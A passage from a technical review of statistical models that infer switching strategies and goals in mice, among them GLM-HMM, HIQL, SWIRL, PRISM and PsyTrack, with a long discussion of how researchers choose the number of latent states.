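In a third test, nine thirsty mice chose between a left and a right spout, only one of which gave water. The water moved to the other spout once the mouse had completed at least 20 trials and chosen correctly on 75% of the last 15.

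This task has no maze, so Zhu and colleagues defined a "location" as the choices and outcomes of the last three trials. Each trial has four possible combinations of choice and outcome, which makes 64 histories. The 64 sessions contained roughly 5,600 trials, or nearly 90 per history. Using the last five trials instead would make 1,024 histories, with only about five trials for each. Three trials of history gave the best predictions of held-out trials.

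Zhu and colleagues describe three goal components:

- Under "exploitation", the mouse repeats a rewarded choice and switches after an unrewarded one, which is the best strategy in this task.
- Under "disengaged", it usually repeats a rewarded choice but picks a side at random after an error.
- Under "exploration", it tends to switch sides whether or not its last choice earned water.

The mice chose correctly on 74% of trials overall. Their accuracy was 86% under exploitation, and 64% and 56% under the other two components. As with the GLM-HMM, part of this difference arises because the choices determine which component a trial belongs to.

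Exploration occurred mainly in the first few trials after the water moved, and lasted only a few trials. It was more likely when the mouse had been exploiting just before the move. This supports Zhu and colleagues' view that exploration is a deliberate response by an engaged mouse, unlike the random choices of a disengaged one.

But these components look more like strategies than goals. The mice were thirsty and presumably wanted water under all three. HIQL includes water only as part of the mouse's history, so if a mouse alternates between spouts, the model can only describe it as valuing switching sides. Such a reward function restates the strategy without explaining why the mouse uses it.

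### SWIRL and the 90-second rule

In HIQL, a mouse is as likely to switch goals in a random corridor as at the water port. But a thirsty mouse has a good reason to switch at the port, because it must wait 90 seconds between drops. The wait also means that arriving at the port can be rewarding while staying there is not.

SWIRL (switching inverse reinforcement learning) addresses both problems. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* describes it as a generalization of HIQL in which the transition matrix can differ between locations and the reward can depend on the last L locations instead of only the current one. Researchers supply the paths, K, and L, and the method again estimates everything else by expectation-maximization.

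In the tunnel, suppose a mouse with the water goal switches to home with probability 0.8 after a step at the port, and every other switch has probability 0.02. Once the mouse has drunk, SWIRL's predicted probability that it has the home goal on the next step is 0.80, compared with 0.11 for HIQL. Given the whole run, SWIRL puts the probability of the water goal at over 0.99 while the mouse drinks and 0.02 as it leaves, compared with 0.90 and 0.11 for HIQL.

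The two methods differ more if the mouse briefly turns around halfway to the port. HIQL assigns a roughly 10% probability that the mouse wanted to go home for a moment. SWIRL assigns less than 1% and treats the turn as a mistake, because mice rarely switch goals at that point on the path.

Neither addition measures time. If L is small, SWIRL can't distinguish a mouse that returns to the port after 30 seconds from one that returns after three minutes. This may matter less than it seems, because the mice didn't time their visits well. Rosenberg and colleagues report that many fast trips to the port late in the night earned no reward because the 90 seconds hadn't passed.

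#### What two locations of history add

The main labyrinth results use an L of 2, so the reward depends on the current and previous locations, which is equivalent to a reward for each move. Within a goal component, the mouse's choice still depends only on its current location, because its next move doesn't change the reward for its last one. HIQL also allows a separate reward for each action at each location, which is equivalent in a maze. The policy can depend on where the mouse came from only when L is 3 or more.

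The researchers treat the simplest version of SWIRL, which has neither addition, as equivalent to HIQL, but its rewards depend only on location. An improvement over this version is therefore not necessarily an improvement over the original HIQL.

In the first comparison, a simulated agent alternated between home and water in a 5 × 5 grid. It received the water reward for arriving at the water square or leaving it, but not for staying. It was more likely to switch to the home goal after visiting the water and to the water goal after returning home. From 200 runs of 500 steps, only the version of SWIRL with both additions accurately recovered the rewards. The versions with location-dependent switches also assigned steps to the right goal much more reliably.

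The full version still gave reasonable results when the researchers scrambled up to 30% of the locations and actions in the training data. But the simulated agent had both features that SWIRL adds, so these results show that the method can find such features, not that mice have them.

#### Water, home and exploration in long recordings

For the real labyrinth, the researchers cut the thirsty mice's paths into 238 stretches of 500 steps. Mice made about 2,000 decisions an hour, so each stretch covers about 15 minutes. Unlike the earlier analyses, this one did not select runs that resembled one another.

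SWIRL inferred three components, which were water, home and explore. Both additions improved its predictions of held-out stretches. In an example stretch, port visits came near the end of water segments and entrance visits usually came at the end of home segments, although the researchers had not given the model either location. In the simpler versions, some water segments never included a port visit, and the inferred goal often switched back and forth rapidly.

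The inferred rewards partly reflect the 90-second rule. On a scale from 0 to 1, the explore component's reward was 1.0 for leaving the port, 0.4 for staying there and 0.7 for arriving from elsewhere. In the water component, the reward for reaching the port was high wherever the mouse had been before. A mouse with the water goal therefore has little reason to leave, and in the model it leaves mainly because it switches to another goal.

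A mouse that drinks and heads straight home would appear as a water segment followed by a home segment. In these longer recordings, a water segment followed by an explore segment should be more common, because the mice kept exploring after about 90% of drinks. However, arriving at the port while exploring has a reward of 0.7, which suggests that the components don't fully separate the water and explore goals, and that a mouse with the explore goal still has some interest in water.

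Versions with an L of 3 or 4 predicted the mice's choices even better, but divided the paths in much the same way. The better prediction agrees with Rosenberg and colleagues' finding that an exploring mouse's next move depends strongly on its current location and about three earlier ones. A reward function with enough history can capture the turning habits they described, so the improvement doesn't have to come from goals.

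Longer histories also take more computation. The maze's 127 locations form 16,129 possible pairs, and each location added to the history multiplies that number by 127, although the maze's walls rule out most combinations. Fitting the model took 15 to 30 minutes with an L of 2, and two to three hours with an L of 4, on a different graphics processor.

#### Dopamine in an empty arena

SWIRL's other data set comes from *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* (2023), in which Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues filmed mice exploring an empty arena in the dark, with no explicit reward. They also measured dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in putting together sequences of natural behavior. Software divided the behavior into "syllables", such as pausing, rearing or grooming, with a median length of 0.4 seconds.

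The SWIRL analysis treats the current syllable as the location and the next syllable as the action, so the reward function describes how much the mouse values following one syllable with another. The researchers kept the nine most frequent syllables, merged repeats, and used 159 stretches of 300 syllables each.

They inferred five reward maps, whose correlations with average dopamine fluctuations were 0.40, 0.04, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.27. They conclude from the two highest correlations that dopamine reflects reward to some extent while the mouse is in the corresponding components. The highest correlation, 0.48, accounts for less than a quarter of the variation.

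The correlations also have a simpler explanation. Markowitz and colleagues had already found that mice used a syllable more in sessions where more dopamine accompanied it. A reward map assigns high values to frequent behavior, so it could correlate with dopamine even if the mice never switched goals. Comparing the five maps with a single map for the whole session would better test whether the switches matter.

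The direct evidence that dopamine acts as a reward in this setting comes from an experiment by Markowitz and colleagues, who used light to trigger dopamine release during particular syllables and found that this reinforced their use. This result supports inferring rewards for syllables, but not the division into five goals.

All versions of SWIRL predicted the sequence of syllables better than hidden Markov models that learn the probability of each next syllable directly. The SWIRL researchers take this as a sign that learning rewards helps. But a reward function with a separate reward for each pair of syllables can produce any set of these probabilities, so the simplest version of SWIRL and the standard hidden Markov model can describe exactly the same behavior. The difference in how well they predict probably comes from how the algorithms fit the data.

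The best model for the arena had switches that depended on location and rewards that did not depend on history. Adding the previous syllable to the rewards made predictions worse. The researchers suspect that merging repeated syllables caused this by making the time between steps uneven. The extra history also adds many parameters.

Two of the five components favor pausing, and these two became more common later in the recordings. This matches the known tendency of mice to become less active over a session. Describing the change as a switch of goals adds little to the observation that the mice slowed down.

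### PRISM and causes that build up

Thirst and fatigue build up over many steps, so a model that uses only the last goal or the last few locations can't track them. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (PRISM), posted in May 2026, replaces the transition matrix with a small recurrent neural network, which updates a summary of the sequence so far at each step. PRISM's network also outputs a weight for every goal component at each step, and the weights add up to 1.

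PRISM needs the paths, K and the probabilities of reaching each location after each action. It estimates the network's parameters and K reward functions, using the same reward solver as HIQL. The probability of component k at a given step is proportional to

network weight for k × P(action, given component k)

Suppose the mouse in the tunnel usually waits by the port after each of its first three drinks and goes home after the fourth. The network could learn to give the home component a weight of 0.2 after the first drink and 0.8 after the fourth. If the mouse then takes a step away from the port, the probability that it is heading home is 0.69 after the first drink and 0.97 after the fourth. HIQL cannot count drinks, and SWIRL could do so only with a history long enough to include all of them.

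Unlike the other two methods, PRISM has no backward pass, so it is faster but can't use later steps to help identify the goal at an earlier one. In the HIQL example, the backward pass lowered the probability of the water goal from 0.47 to 0.11 as the mouse left the port.

#### A hidden frustration counter

To test whether PRISM can learn causes that build up, the researchers changed the grid in which an agent sometimes gives up. The new agent has a hidden frustration counter, c, which starts at zero and rises by one each time the agent hits a barrier. The probability of switching goals is 0.15 × c, capped at 0.9, and the counter resets after a switch. The first barrier therefore leads to a switch 15% of the time, and the third 45% of the time if the agent hasn't switched before.

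PRISM predicted held-out runs best, with HIQL close behind. In an example run, PRISM's probability that the agent had given up rose with the counter and jumped after repeated barriers. This shows that the network can detect a cause that neither the current location nor the current goal reveals.

PRISM's advantage in recovering the goals is less clear. The researchers used the true rewards to calculate the value of each location under the agent's real policy and under the inferred one, then compared the two. For the "abandon" goal, the average error was 5.60 for PRISM, 6.12 for HIQL and 6.74 for a model with a single reward function. For the other goal, the errors were 2.40, 2.51 and 2.06. The single-reward model did best there, probably because every run begins with that goal and the model mostly learns it, but the paper describes PRISM as best on both goals. The small gap between PRISM and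 HIQL suggests that HIQL's wrong assumption about switching had little effect on accuracy here, as in the original grid.

#### PRISM in the labyrinth

PRISM's labyrinth analysis used the same 238 stretches as SWIRL's and also found water, home and explore components. The water component leads from the entrance to the port, the home component leads back to the entrance, and the explore component has no dominant destination. PRISM's average log-likelihood per step on held-out data was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL, which means PRISM assigned each choice a probability about 8% higher on average.

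This comparison may be unfair because, in the labyrinth, the network's input at each step includes the action the mouse takes at that step. Suppose a mouse turns left or right at random, and a model has one component that always predicts left and another that always predicts right. When the input includes a left turn, the network can put all its weight on the first component. The model then assigns that turn a probability of 1, and so gets a perfect score on random behavior. PRISM's likelihood uses weights of this kind, so it is not a true forecast of the next choice, whereas SWIRL infers the goal without using that choice.

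In the labyrinth experiment, the training procedure also builds in some of the goals' persistence by penalizing the network for changing its weights from one step to the next. The researchers set these penalties to zero in their other experiments, including one on a robot arm. They show that the penalties produce coherent segments whose boundaries match visits to the port and the entrance. This makes the segments easier to interpret, but their length partly reflects the chosen penalty, so it doesn't directly measure how long a mouse keeps a goal.

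The choice of network matters too. With a transformer, a more complex kind of network, the score in the labyrinth was −0.87, the same as for a single reward function. PRISM has a longer memory than the other methods, but that memory resets every 500 steps. It can therefore cover several drinks within a quarter of an hour, but not the changes in a mouse's thirst over a seven-hour night.

PRISM and SWIRL model switches very differently, so their agreement on three goals is reassuring about the calculations. It is weaker evidence about mice in general, because both analyses used the same stretches of data from the same ten animals. The PRISM researchers also chose three components partly to make their results comparable with SWIRL's.

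## Choosing the number of states or goals

Researchers have to choose the number of states or goals, K, because none of these methods determines it on its own. They fit models with several values of K and then pick one, which is partly why the same ten thirsty mice have two goals in some analyses and three in others. The choice also affects much of what researchers report afterward, such as how often an animal switches and how much time it spends in each state.

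### Why extra states always improve the fit

A model with four latent states can reproduce any model with three by never entering the fourth. Its best fit to the training data is therefore at least as good, and usually a little better, because the extra weights can fit chance patterns in the data. A GLM-HMM with 90 latent states could even reproduce a 90-trial session perfectly. State 1 would always lead to state 2, state 2 to state 3, and so on, and each state would have a strong bias toward the way the mouse turned on the corresponding trial.

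A model that exactly reproduces the 90 turns from one mouse's session would predict the same turns in the same order for the next session, and give a probability near zero to every turn that came out differently. Researchers therefore usually compare models by their held-out likelihood, the probability that a fitted model gives to data not used to fit it. An extra state raises the held-out likelihood only if the pattern it captures occurs again in the new data. Ashwood and colleagues show that, for two of the people who compared clouds of moving dots, the training likelihood rises with every added state while the held-out likelihood starts to fall.

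### Bits per trial

The likelihood of a long record is a tiny number, so researchers work with its logarithm. Ashwood and colleagues convert it into bits per trial:

bits per trial = (LL_model − LL_baseline) / (n × log 2)

LL_model is the natural logarithm of the probability of n held-out choices under the model. LL_baseline is the same quantity under a model in which the probability of going right is the same on every trial and equals the fraction of trials on which the mouse went right in the training data. Dividing by log 2 converts natural logarithms to bits.

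Suppose a mouse goes right half the time, and a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4 to the mouse's next four choices. The product is 0.26, compared with 0.0625 for a coin-flip baseline that assigns 0.5 to each choice. The choices are therefore 4.1 times as probable under the model, a gain of 2.05 bits in total, or 0.51 bits per trial. A model that assigned a probability of 1 to every choice the mouse made would score 1 bit per trial.

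For the example mouse in the wheel task, the three-state model's 9% advantage over the single logistic rule is about 0.13 bits per trial. Over 900 held-out trials, that adds up to 117 bits, which makes the held-out data about 10^35 times more probable under the three-state model. In the flashing-light task, the four-state model's advantage over the lapse model was only 0.025 bits per trial, or 1.7% per choice, but it still made the held-out data about 10^18 times more probable.

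Almost any steady gain therefore looks overwhelming on a long record. A gain of 0.01 bits per trial makes 500 trials 32 times more probable and 5,000 trials about 10^15 times more probable, although the per-trial difference between the models is the same. The factor also exaggerates how certain the result is. The example mouse's 900 trials came from only ten sessions, and if one odd session had supplied most of the 117 bits, the advantage might not recur. Counting how many sessions or animals show the gain is more informative. The three-state model beat both simpler models in all 37 mice.

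### Holding out sessions or trials

To compare numbers of states, Ashwood and colleagues fitted each model to four fifths of a mouse's sessions, scored it on the held-out sessions, and repeated this until every session had served as test data. The score comes from the forward pass, so the model predicts each choice only from earlier choices in the same session.

The alternative is to hide single trials and infer the mouse's state from the trials on both sides. They used this method to measure how many choices the model predicted correctly. This is easier. Suppose there are two states, each with a stay probability of 0.96, and the mouse was certainly engaged on the trials just before and after the hidden one. The probability that it was engaged on the hidden trial is then 0.998, compared with 0.96 if only the earlier trial is known.

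Ashwood and colleagues preferred to hold out whole sessions because they expected mice to vary more between sessions than within them. This can affect the choice of K. Suppose a mouse has a sore paw one day and turns the wheel strangely throughout the session. If the researchers hold out single trials, an extra state for that day improves the score, because the model was fitted to other trials from the same session. If they hold out the whole session, the model is fitted without any of its trials, and a state learned from one bad day improves the score only if the mouse has another like it.

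Neither method tests whether the states carry over to a new animal. In the long labyrinth recordings, a held-out stretch of 500 steps usually comes from a night that is also in the training data, so a goal component that fits only one mouse can still raise the score.

### Penalizing parameters

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) avoids holding out data and charges each model for its parameters instead:

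BIC = −2 × LL + p × log(T)

Here LL is the log-likelihood of the training data, p is the number of free parameters and T is the number of trials. The model with the lowest BIC wins. A GLM-HMM with K states and M inputs has

p = K × M + K × (K − 1) + (K − 1)

free parameters, which are the weights, the transition probabilities and the initial probabilities. With the four inputs of the wheel task and 3,000 trials, the penalties are:

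| K | Free parameters | BIC penalty | Gain needed over K − 1 states (bits per trial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 32 | – |
| 2 | 11 | 88 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 20 | 160 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 31 | 248 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 44 | 352 | 0.025 |

Each new state adds more parameters than the last, because it needs transition probabilities to and from all the others. It must therefore improve the fit by more to justify including it. But the required improvement per trial falls as the number of trials grows. With 30,000 trials, a fourth state would have to improve the fit by only 0.003 bits per trial.

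An older score, the Akaike information criterion (AIC), replaces log(T) with 2 and so penalizes extra states less. On 3,000 trials, a fourth state that added 0.005 bits per trial would improve the AIC. In *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) explain that the AIC is meant to select the model that best predicts new data, while BIC is meant to select the one most likely to be true. Statisticians have proved that BIC finds the right number of components for mixtures of independent observations under mild conditions, but Pohle and colleagues note that the corresponding result for hidden Markov models is not fully established.

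Held-out likelihood is closer to the AIC, and the two are equivalent for large samples. This calls for caution, because ecologists have often found that the AIC selects far more states than they expected. Pohle and colleagues also cite 2008 simulations by Celeux and Durand in which held-out likelihood was no better than the BIC at finding an adequate number of states. A rise in held-out likelihood is good evidence that a model predicts better, but it does not show how many states the animal has.

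### What researchers chose

In practice, researchers often look at the scores and then keep fewer states than the scores would allow:

| Data | Model | What the scores favored | K chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel task, mice | GLM-HMM | slight gains up to 5 | 3 |
| Flashing light, mice | GLM-HMM | 3 and 4 nearly equal | 4 |
| Moving dots, people | GLM-HMM | 2 for most people | 2 |
| Labyrinth, selected runs of thirsty mice | dynamic IRL | leveling off at 2 | 2 |
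| Labyrinth, selected runs of thirsty mice | HIQL | lowest BIC at 2 | 2 |
| Labyrinth, long stretches | SWIRL | leveling off after 4 | 3 |
| Labyrinth, long stretches | PRISM | still rising at 6 | 3 |
| Two water spouts, mice | HIQL | 2 or 3 by BIC | 3 |
| Empty arena, mice | SWIRL | 5, the most tried | 5 |

In the wheel task, Ashwood and colleagues kept three states because the model was simpler and easier to interpret, and a fourth state mostly split the engaged state into two with slightly different biases. Mohammadi and colleagues, who analyzed whole sessions, focused on four states, including two engaged states with opposite biases. Both choices are defensible, because a slight bias means little in the first 90 trials but can reflect the side where the patch appears more often in later blocks.

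For the simulated mice with exactly three states, the held-out likelihood peaked at three states, but for the real mice it kept rising slightly with a fourth and fifth. The real mice therefore probably differ from a three-state GLM-HMM in some way, although the difference need not be another strategy.

In the flashing-light task, the same researchers kept a fourth state, although it improved predictions only slightly. The four-state model scored better in most of the mice, and the extra state matched a recognizable strategy, "win-stay". In both tasks, the decision depended largely on whether the extra state had a clear interpretation.

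#### Two or three goals in the labyrinth

Ashwood and colleagues chose two goal maps for the thirsty mice in the labyrinth because the held-out likelihood began to level off at two, and a third map only repeated the water map. Stopping where the curve flattens is sensible with this method because, on the simulated agent with two true maps, models with two and three maps predicted equally well, so the highest score alone would not have identified the right number. Zhu and colleagues also chose two components, for both thirsty and non-thirsty mice, because BIC was lowest at two.

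*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* compares two to five components on the longer recordings. The main text describes three as the best fit, but in the appendix the held-out likelihood levels off only after four. The fourth component split exploration into two parts with similar reward maps, and the researchers presented three "for simplicity".

These answers conflict less than they seem to. The analyses with two goals used short runs that mostly went to the water port and then home, while those with three used long stretches that still contained the exploration in between. The number of goals therefore applies only to a particular set of recordings, and selecting different recordings from the same night can change it.

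The amount of data also matters, especially for BIC. Each goal has 508 parameters, one reward for each of four actions at 127 locations. If BIC counts them all, a third goal has to make each choice about 70% more probable to lower the BIC on the roughly 4,000 decisions in the selected runs. On the 119,000 decisions in the long stretches, 2.5% is enough. The 70% requirement is probably too strict, because the selected runs leave much of the maze unvisited, and rewards for unvisited locations add to the penalty without improving the fit.

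In the task with two water spouts, Zhu and colleagues found both two and three components reasonable by BIC, and chose three because they were easier to interpret biologically. They consider it an advantage that researchers can choose the number of components, K, to suit their expertise and the level of detail they want. That is reasonable if the aim is a useful description, but a K chosen this way is not a finding about the mouse.

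The SWIRL analysis of mice in an empty arena is less convincing. The researchers used five components because the held-out likelihood plateaued there, but five was the largest number they tested, so they could not tell whether a sixth would have raised the likelihood further.

### PRISM's rising scores

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* reports scores for one to six components on the long labyrinth stretches. They are average log-likelihoods per step on held-out data, so a higher (less negative) number is better:

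| K | Held-out score | Typical probability of the mouse's choice | Improvement per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | 0.42 | – |
| 2 | −0.760 | 0.47 | 12% |
| 3 | −0.646 | 0.52 | 12% |
| 4 | −0.587 | 0.56 | 6% |
| 5 | −0.546 | 0.58 | 4% |
| 6 | −0.521 | 0.59 | 2% |

These scores do not plateau, although the paper cites a plateau beginning at four components as part of its case for using three. The gains do shrink after the third component, which is a better argument for three. Elsewhere, the paper states that the score rises with every added component and that too many components break paths into segments nobody can name.

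The researchers faced the same problem with recordings of people steering a robot arm. The held-out score rose from −2.52 with one component to −0.82 with six and did not level off. They presented four components because the segments became too brief to interpret with five or more.

How much the labyrinth scores reveal about K depends on how PRISM computes them. The paper gives no formula for the held-out score, but the most natural one would average the components' predictions with the network's weights:

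score at step t = log [sum over k of weight_k,t × P(action t, given component k)]

The network's input when it sets these weights includes the action that the score is supposed to predict. With one component this makes no difference, because the weight is always 1, but each added component gives the network another way to match that action. Holding out data would not prevent this, because the held-out actions are also input to the network.

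The penalties on changing the weights make this shortcut harder to exploit in the labyrinth, and the real scores are far from perfect. But if PRISM uses this formula, some of the improvement with K could come from the shortcut, so the scores are not good evidence that the mice have four, five or six goals. SWIRL avoids the shortcut because its score comes from the forward pass. One test for the problem in PRISM would be to give the network only the actions up to the previous step. Another would be to score the model on simulated mice that move at random, where extra components should not improve the score.

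### Why a wrong model needs surplus states

Even a properly computed score can favor too many states. Every latent-state model leaves out some aspects of the animal's behavior, and extra states often improve the fit by compensating for these omissions.

A model may need several latent states to fit the dwell times of a single strategy. Suppose a mouse's engaged spells last 25 trials on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A single latent state with an average dwell time of 25 trials has a standard deviation of 24.5, so it predicts too many very short and very long spells. Five identical engaged states in a row, each lasting five trials on average, also give a mean of 25 trials, but a standard deviation of 10. A model with these copies would describe the mouse's spells better, although the mouse has only one engaged strategy.

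Real mice may cause a similar problem. The example mouse in the wheel task stayed engaged for some entire sessions, and two engaged states with different dwell times could describe this mixture of short and very long spells. This might partly explain why adding a fourth state that split the engaged one improved the predictions.

Pohle and colleagues simulated animals with two true states and added structure that a standard hidden Markov model ignores. Their seven scenarios include outliers, differences between individuals, changes over time, and dwell times that do not follow a Markov chain. Extra states often capture this structure, so both the AIC and BIC tend to select more than two states.

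Most of these complications have counterparts in the mouse data. Pooling mice with different biases can produce a separate state for each kind of mouse. A mouse's behavior can also change over time as it drinks and becomes less thirsty. If a mouse alternates left and right turns in a maze, each turn depends on its recent choices, and some models leave out this dependence.

*Incorporating periodic variability in hidden Markov models for animal movement* warns that field ecologists, too, will generally "discover" many states that are hard to interpret if they use standard models and criteria. Panthers, for instance, are more likely to move long distances at night. A model that leaves out the time of day may use extra states to represent this rhythm, so including the time of day can reduce the number of states needed.

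Collecting more data can make the problem worse. Suppose a fourth state corrects a small mistake in a three-state model and improves the fit by 0.005 bits per trial. Under BIC, the improvement must exceed 0.021 bits per trial with 3,000 trials but only 0.003 with 30,000, so the fourth state would be included only with the larger dataset. A researcher who recorded the same mouse for longer would report an additional state even though the mouse had not changed.

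Another score, the integrated completed likelihood, is less prone to this. It replaces the likelihood of the observations with the joint likelihood of the observations and the most probable sequence of states, and so favors models whose states are easy to tell apart. But Pohle and colleagues report that it can select too few states, and it would probably work poorly for the flashing-light mice, whose states differed less from one another. Pohle and colleagues doubt that any single formula could reliably give a sensible number of states, and recommend combining scores with expert knowledge, the aim of the study and checks of the fitted model.

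*Penalized estimation in high-dimensional hidden Markov models with state-specific graphical models (2012)* distinguishes the correct number of states from the best number for prediction, which minimizes the expected error of a given estimation method. If the model is wrong, no selection method is guaranteed to find the former, but the latter still exists. Held-out likelihood is a reasonable way to look for the best number for prediction, as long as researchers do not mistake that number for a count of the animal's strategies.

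### Letting a prior choose

Some models treat the number of states as unknown and infer it along with the other unknowns. They start from a prior that allows any number of states and compute the probability of each number given the data. This is appealing because researchers don't have to choose K by hand, but the prior strongly influences the result, and the method has its own failures.

The Dirichlet process is a common prior for this purpose. It assigns observations to groups one at a time. After n observations, the next one starts a new group with probability c / (n + c), where the researcher sets c, and otherwise joins an existing group with a probability proportional to that group's size. With c equal to 1, the expected number of groups under this prior is about five for 100 observations and about ten for 10,000, so it grows with the length of the record.

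An infinite hidden Markov model uses a related prior for the transitions between states, so the number of possible states has no limit. Zhu and colleagues note that Dirichlet process models represent the persistence of states poorly, a weakness Emily Fox identified in her 2009 doctoral thesis. These models often create redundant states and switch rapidly between them. If two states have almost the same weights, alternating between them barely affects the predictions, and a prior that gives no extra probability to staying in the same state does little to discourage it.

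The "sticky" version adds such a preference. It works like the GLM-HMM's prior, except that most of the imaginary transitions go from a state to itself. With three states and one imaginary transition from each state to every state, including itself, the expected probability of staying is one third before any data. Adding 20 more imaginary transitions from each state to itself raises it to 0.91.

The 2014 Bayesian method for inferring goals used a sticky prior of this kind, and Zhu and colleagues credit it with solving the problem of rapid switching. The prior also builds persistence into the model, so long dwell times are convincing only if they still appear when the prior favors staying less strongly.

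Another approach is to put a prior on the number of components in a finite mixture model. If the model describes each component perfectly, the posterior concentrates on the true number as the data accumulate. But Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) prove in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* that if the description is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of any particular finite number of components goes to zero as the data accumulate.

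The proof has two steps. Suppose, for example, that we fit a mixture of bell curves to data from two groups, each with a slightly lopsided distribution. First, as the data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on mixtures that are very close to the true distribution. Second, no mixture with a fixed number of bell curves can come arbitrarily close to that distribution. Adding more curves always allows a closer match, so the posterior eventually shifts past any fixed number to larger ones.

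The problem also appears with realistic amounts of data. Cai and colleagues fitted mixtures to measurements of gene activity in cells from the mouse cortex and in lung tissue. At any given sample size, the posterior seemed to settle on a definite number of components, but that number grew as they included more data, so researchers who saw only one sample size would not have noticed the problem.

Setting an upper limit does not solve this. The posterior then typically concentrates at the limit, so if a model allows at most ten components, the estimate will tend to be ten. Dirichlet process mixtures do not solve it either. Cai and colleagues cite proofs by Miller and Harrison that typical uses of these mixtures fail to recover the true number of components even when the shapes of the components are correct.

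Cai and colleagues' theorem assumes independent observations, so it does not strictly apply to hidden Markov models, whose states depend on one another. It also requires that mixtures of the chosen components can approximate the data as closely as desired. But the underlying problem is the same as in Pohle and colleagues' simulations, and a prior over K does not obviously protect against it.

### Checks beyond the likelihood

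Since no score reliably finds the number of states, researchers supplement the likelihood with other criteria. *Seasonal and daily shifts in behavior and resource selection* compares models with two, three and four movement states for a carnivore. The researchers first asked whether the differences between states were biologically realistic. They then required the probability of the most likely state at each step to average above 0.85. This threshold helps reject models with overlapping states, but it can't establish the right number, since a one-state model would assign every step to its only state with a probability of 1.

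Rare states are another warning sign. *Behavioral ontogeny in a pelagic tunicate reveals developmental maturation and context-dependent modulation*, a study of a small free-swimming sea animal, compares models with 5 to 15 states by BIC and held-out likelihood. The researchers selected 14 states, then merged those that covered less than 1% of the video frames into their nearest neighbors, which left 13. Merging simplifies the model, but a rare behavior can be real, and the 1% threshold is a choice, much like K.

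Researchers can test the number of states more directly by simulating many data sets from a fitted three-state model, fitting models with three and four states to each, and recording how much the fourth state improves the held-out likelihood. If the improvement for the real animal is much larger than in the simulations, the three-state model is missing something. To find out whether it is missing a state, researchers can simulate three-state animals with another feature, such as more regular dwell times, and see whether the same improvement appears.

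Researchers can also simulate data from a model to check whether it reproduces a pattern they care about. The 37 wheel mice repeated a choice for more than five trials in a row 6,111 times. Ashwood and colleagues simulated 100 data sets from the three-state model and 100 from each of two lapse models. At least as many of these long runs occurred in 15 of the three-state data sets and in none of the lapse data sets. Three states are therefore enough to account for the long runs, even though four or five states predict individual choices slightly better.

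Random starts provide another check. If most starts lead to the same three states but the fourth is different each time, the fourth is hard to trust. Larger models often have more local optima, so their scores probably vary more between starts. This gives them an advantage if researchers keep the start with the best held-out score, as Zhu and colleagues did. Ashwood and colleagues avoided this by keeping the start with the highest training likelihood.

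An extra state is also more believable if it appears in many animals, especially when each animal is fit separately. But the number of states may really differ between animals. Fitting all the mice in the reversal task with a single K would have hidden their range of two to six states.

Measurements that the model did not use can help most, if they distinguish the states in question. In the wheel task, response times differed between the engaged state and the two biased states combined, which supports separating engaged from biased trials but not dividing them into exactly three states. To support splitting the engaged state in two, response times or pupil size would have to differ between the two new states. In the labyrinth, visits to the water port and the entrance line up with SWIRL's water and home segments, but no similar event marks the boundary between SWIRL's two kinds of exploration.

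Researchers can also repeat their main analysis with neighboring values of K. For the wheel mice, lapses come in long runs whether the model has three states or four, because the fourth state mostly divides the engaged trials. The median dwell time of 24 trials in the engaged state depends more on K, since the four-state model would count a move between two versions of that state as a switch, and the three-state model would not.

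## Are the switches abrupt or gradual?

A GLM-HMM assumes that the mouse jumps from one latent state to another between trials, no matter how many states the model has. If the mouse's attention fades gradually, the model still has to describe the change as one or more jumps.

Suppose an unbiased mouse's stimulus weight falls linearly from 6 to 0 over 60 trials. For a right-side patch of 25% contrast, the probability of turning right falls from 82% to 50%. A model with two latent states would split these trials near the middle and use each half's average weight, roughly 4.5 for the first and 1.5 for the second. Its predicted probability of a right turn would be about 75% for the first 30 trials and 59% for the rest.

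Ashwood and colleagues found that the most probable state of their example mouse often had a probability close to 1, but this doesn't show that the mouse switched abruptly. The model assigns probabilities only among its own states and has no option for gradual change, so the probability can be high even if the mouse changed gradually.

### A model with drifting weights

PsyTrack makes the opposite assumption. Roy, Bak and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting the dynamics of behavior in sensory decision-making experiments*, use the same logistic choice rule as the GLM-HMM, but let every weight change a little after each trial:

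P(right on trial t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w_t · x_t))

w_t = w_t−1 + noise

Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning later used the same kind of random walk for its goal maps, but in the present model each weight has its own σ, the standard deviation of its noise. If every σ is zero, the weights never change and the model is an ordinary logistic regression.

With four inputs and 5,000 trials, PsyTrack must estimate 20,000 weights from 5,000 choices. This is possible only because the random walk links the weights on neighboring trials. The method first looks for the values of σ that make the recorded choices most probable, averaged over all the paths the weights could have taken. It then finds the most probable path given those values.

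Roy and colleagues designed the model largely to study learning, where gradual change is plausible. In one mouse learning the wheel task, the weights for left and right patches first separated in the tenth session, when the mouse also first performed above chance on easy trials. Between sessions, a mouse may also forget or consolidate what it has learned, so an extended version of the model gives each weight a second σ for overnight changes.

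Within a session, however, PsyTrack makes a sudden change look gradual. If the standard deviation of a weight's change per trial (σ) is 0.1, the weight typically moves by 1 over 100 trials, and a fall of 5 in a single trial would be 50 standard deviations. A larger σ lets the estimated weight change faster, but also makes the weights noisier on all the other trials.

*Noise-induced hearing loss delays auditory learning*, which applies PsyTrack to 94,871 trials, describes the smoothness of the curves as estimated rather than imposed. PsyTrack does estimate σ, which controls how much the weights change between trials, but its random walk still rules out long stable periods separated by sudden jumps. A smooth PsyTrack curve is therefore no better evidence of gradual change than confident GLM-HMM state assignments are of abrupt change. Comparing how well the two models predict held-out choices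 is more informative.

### The test on 37 mice

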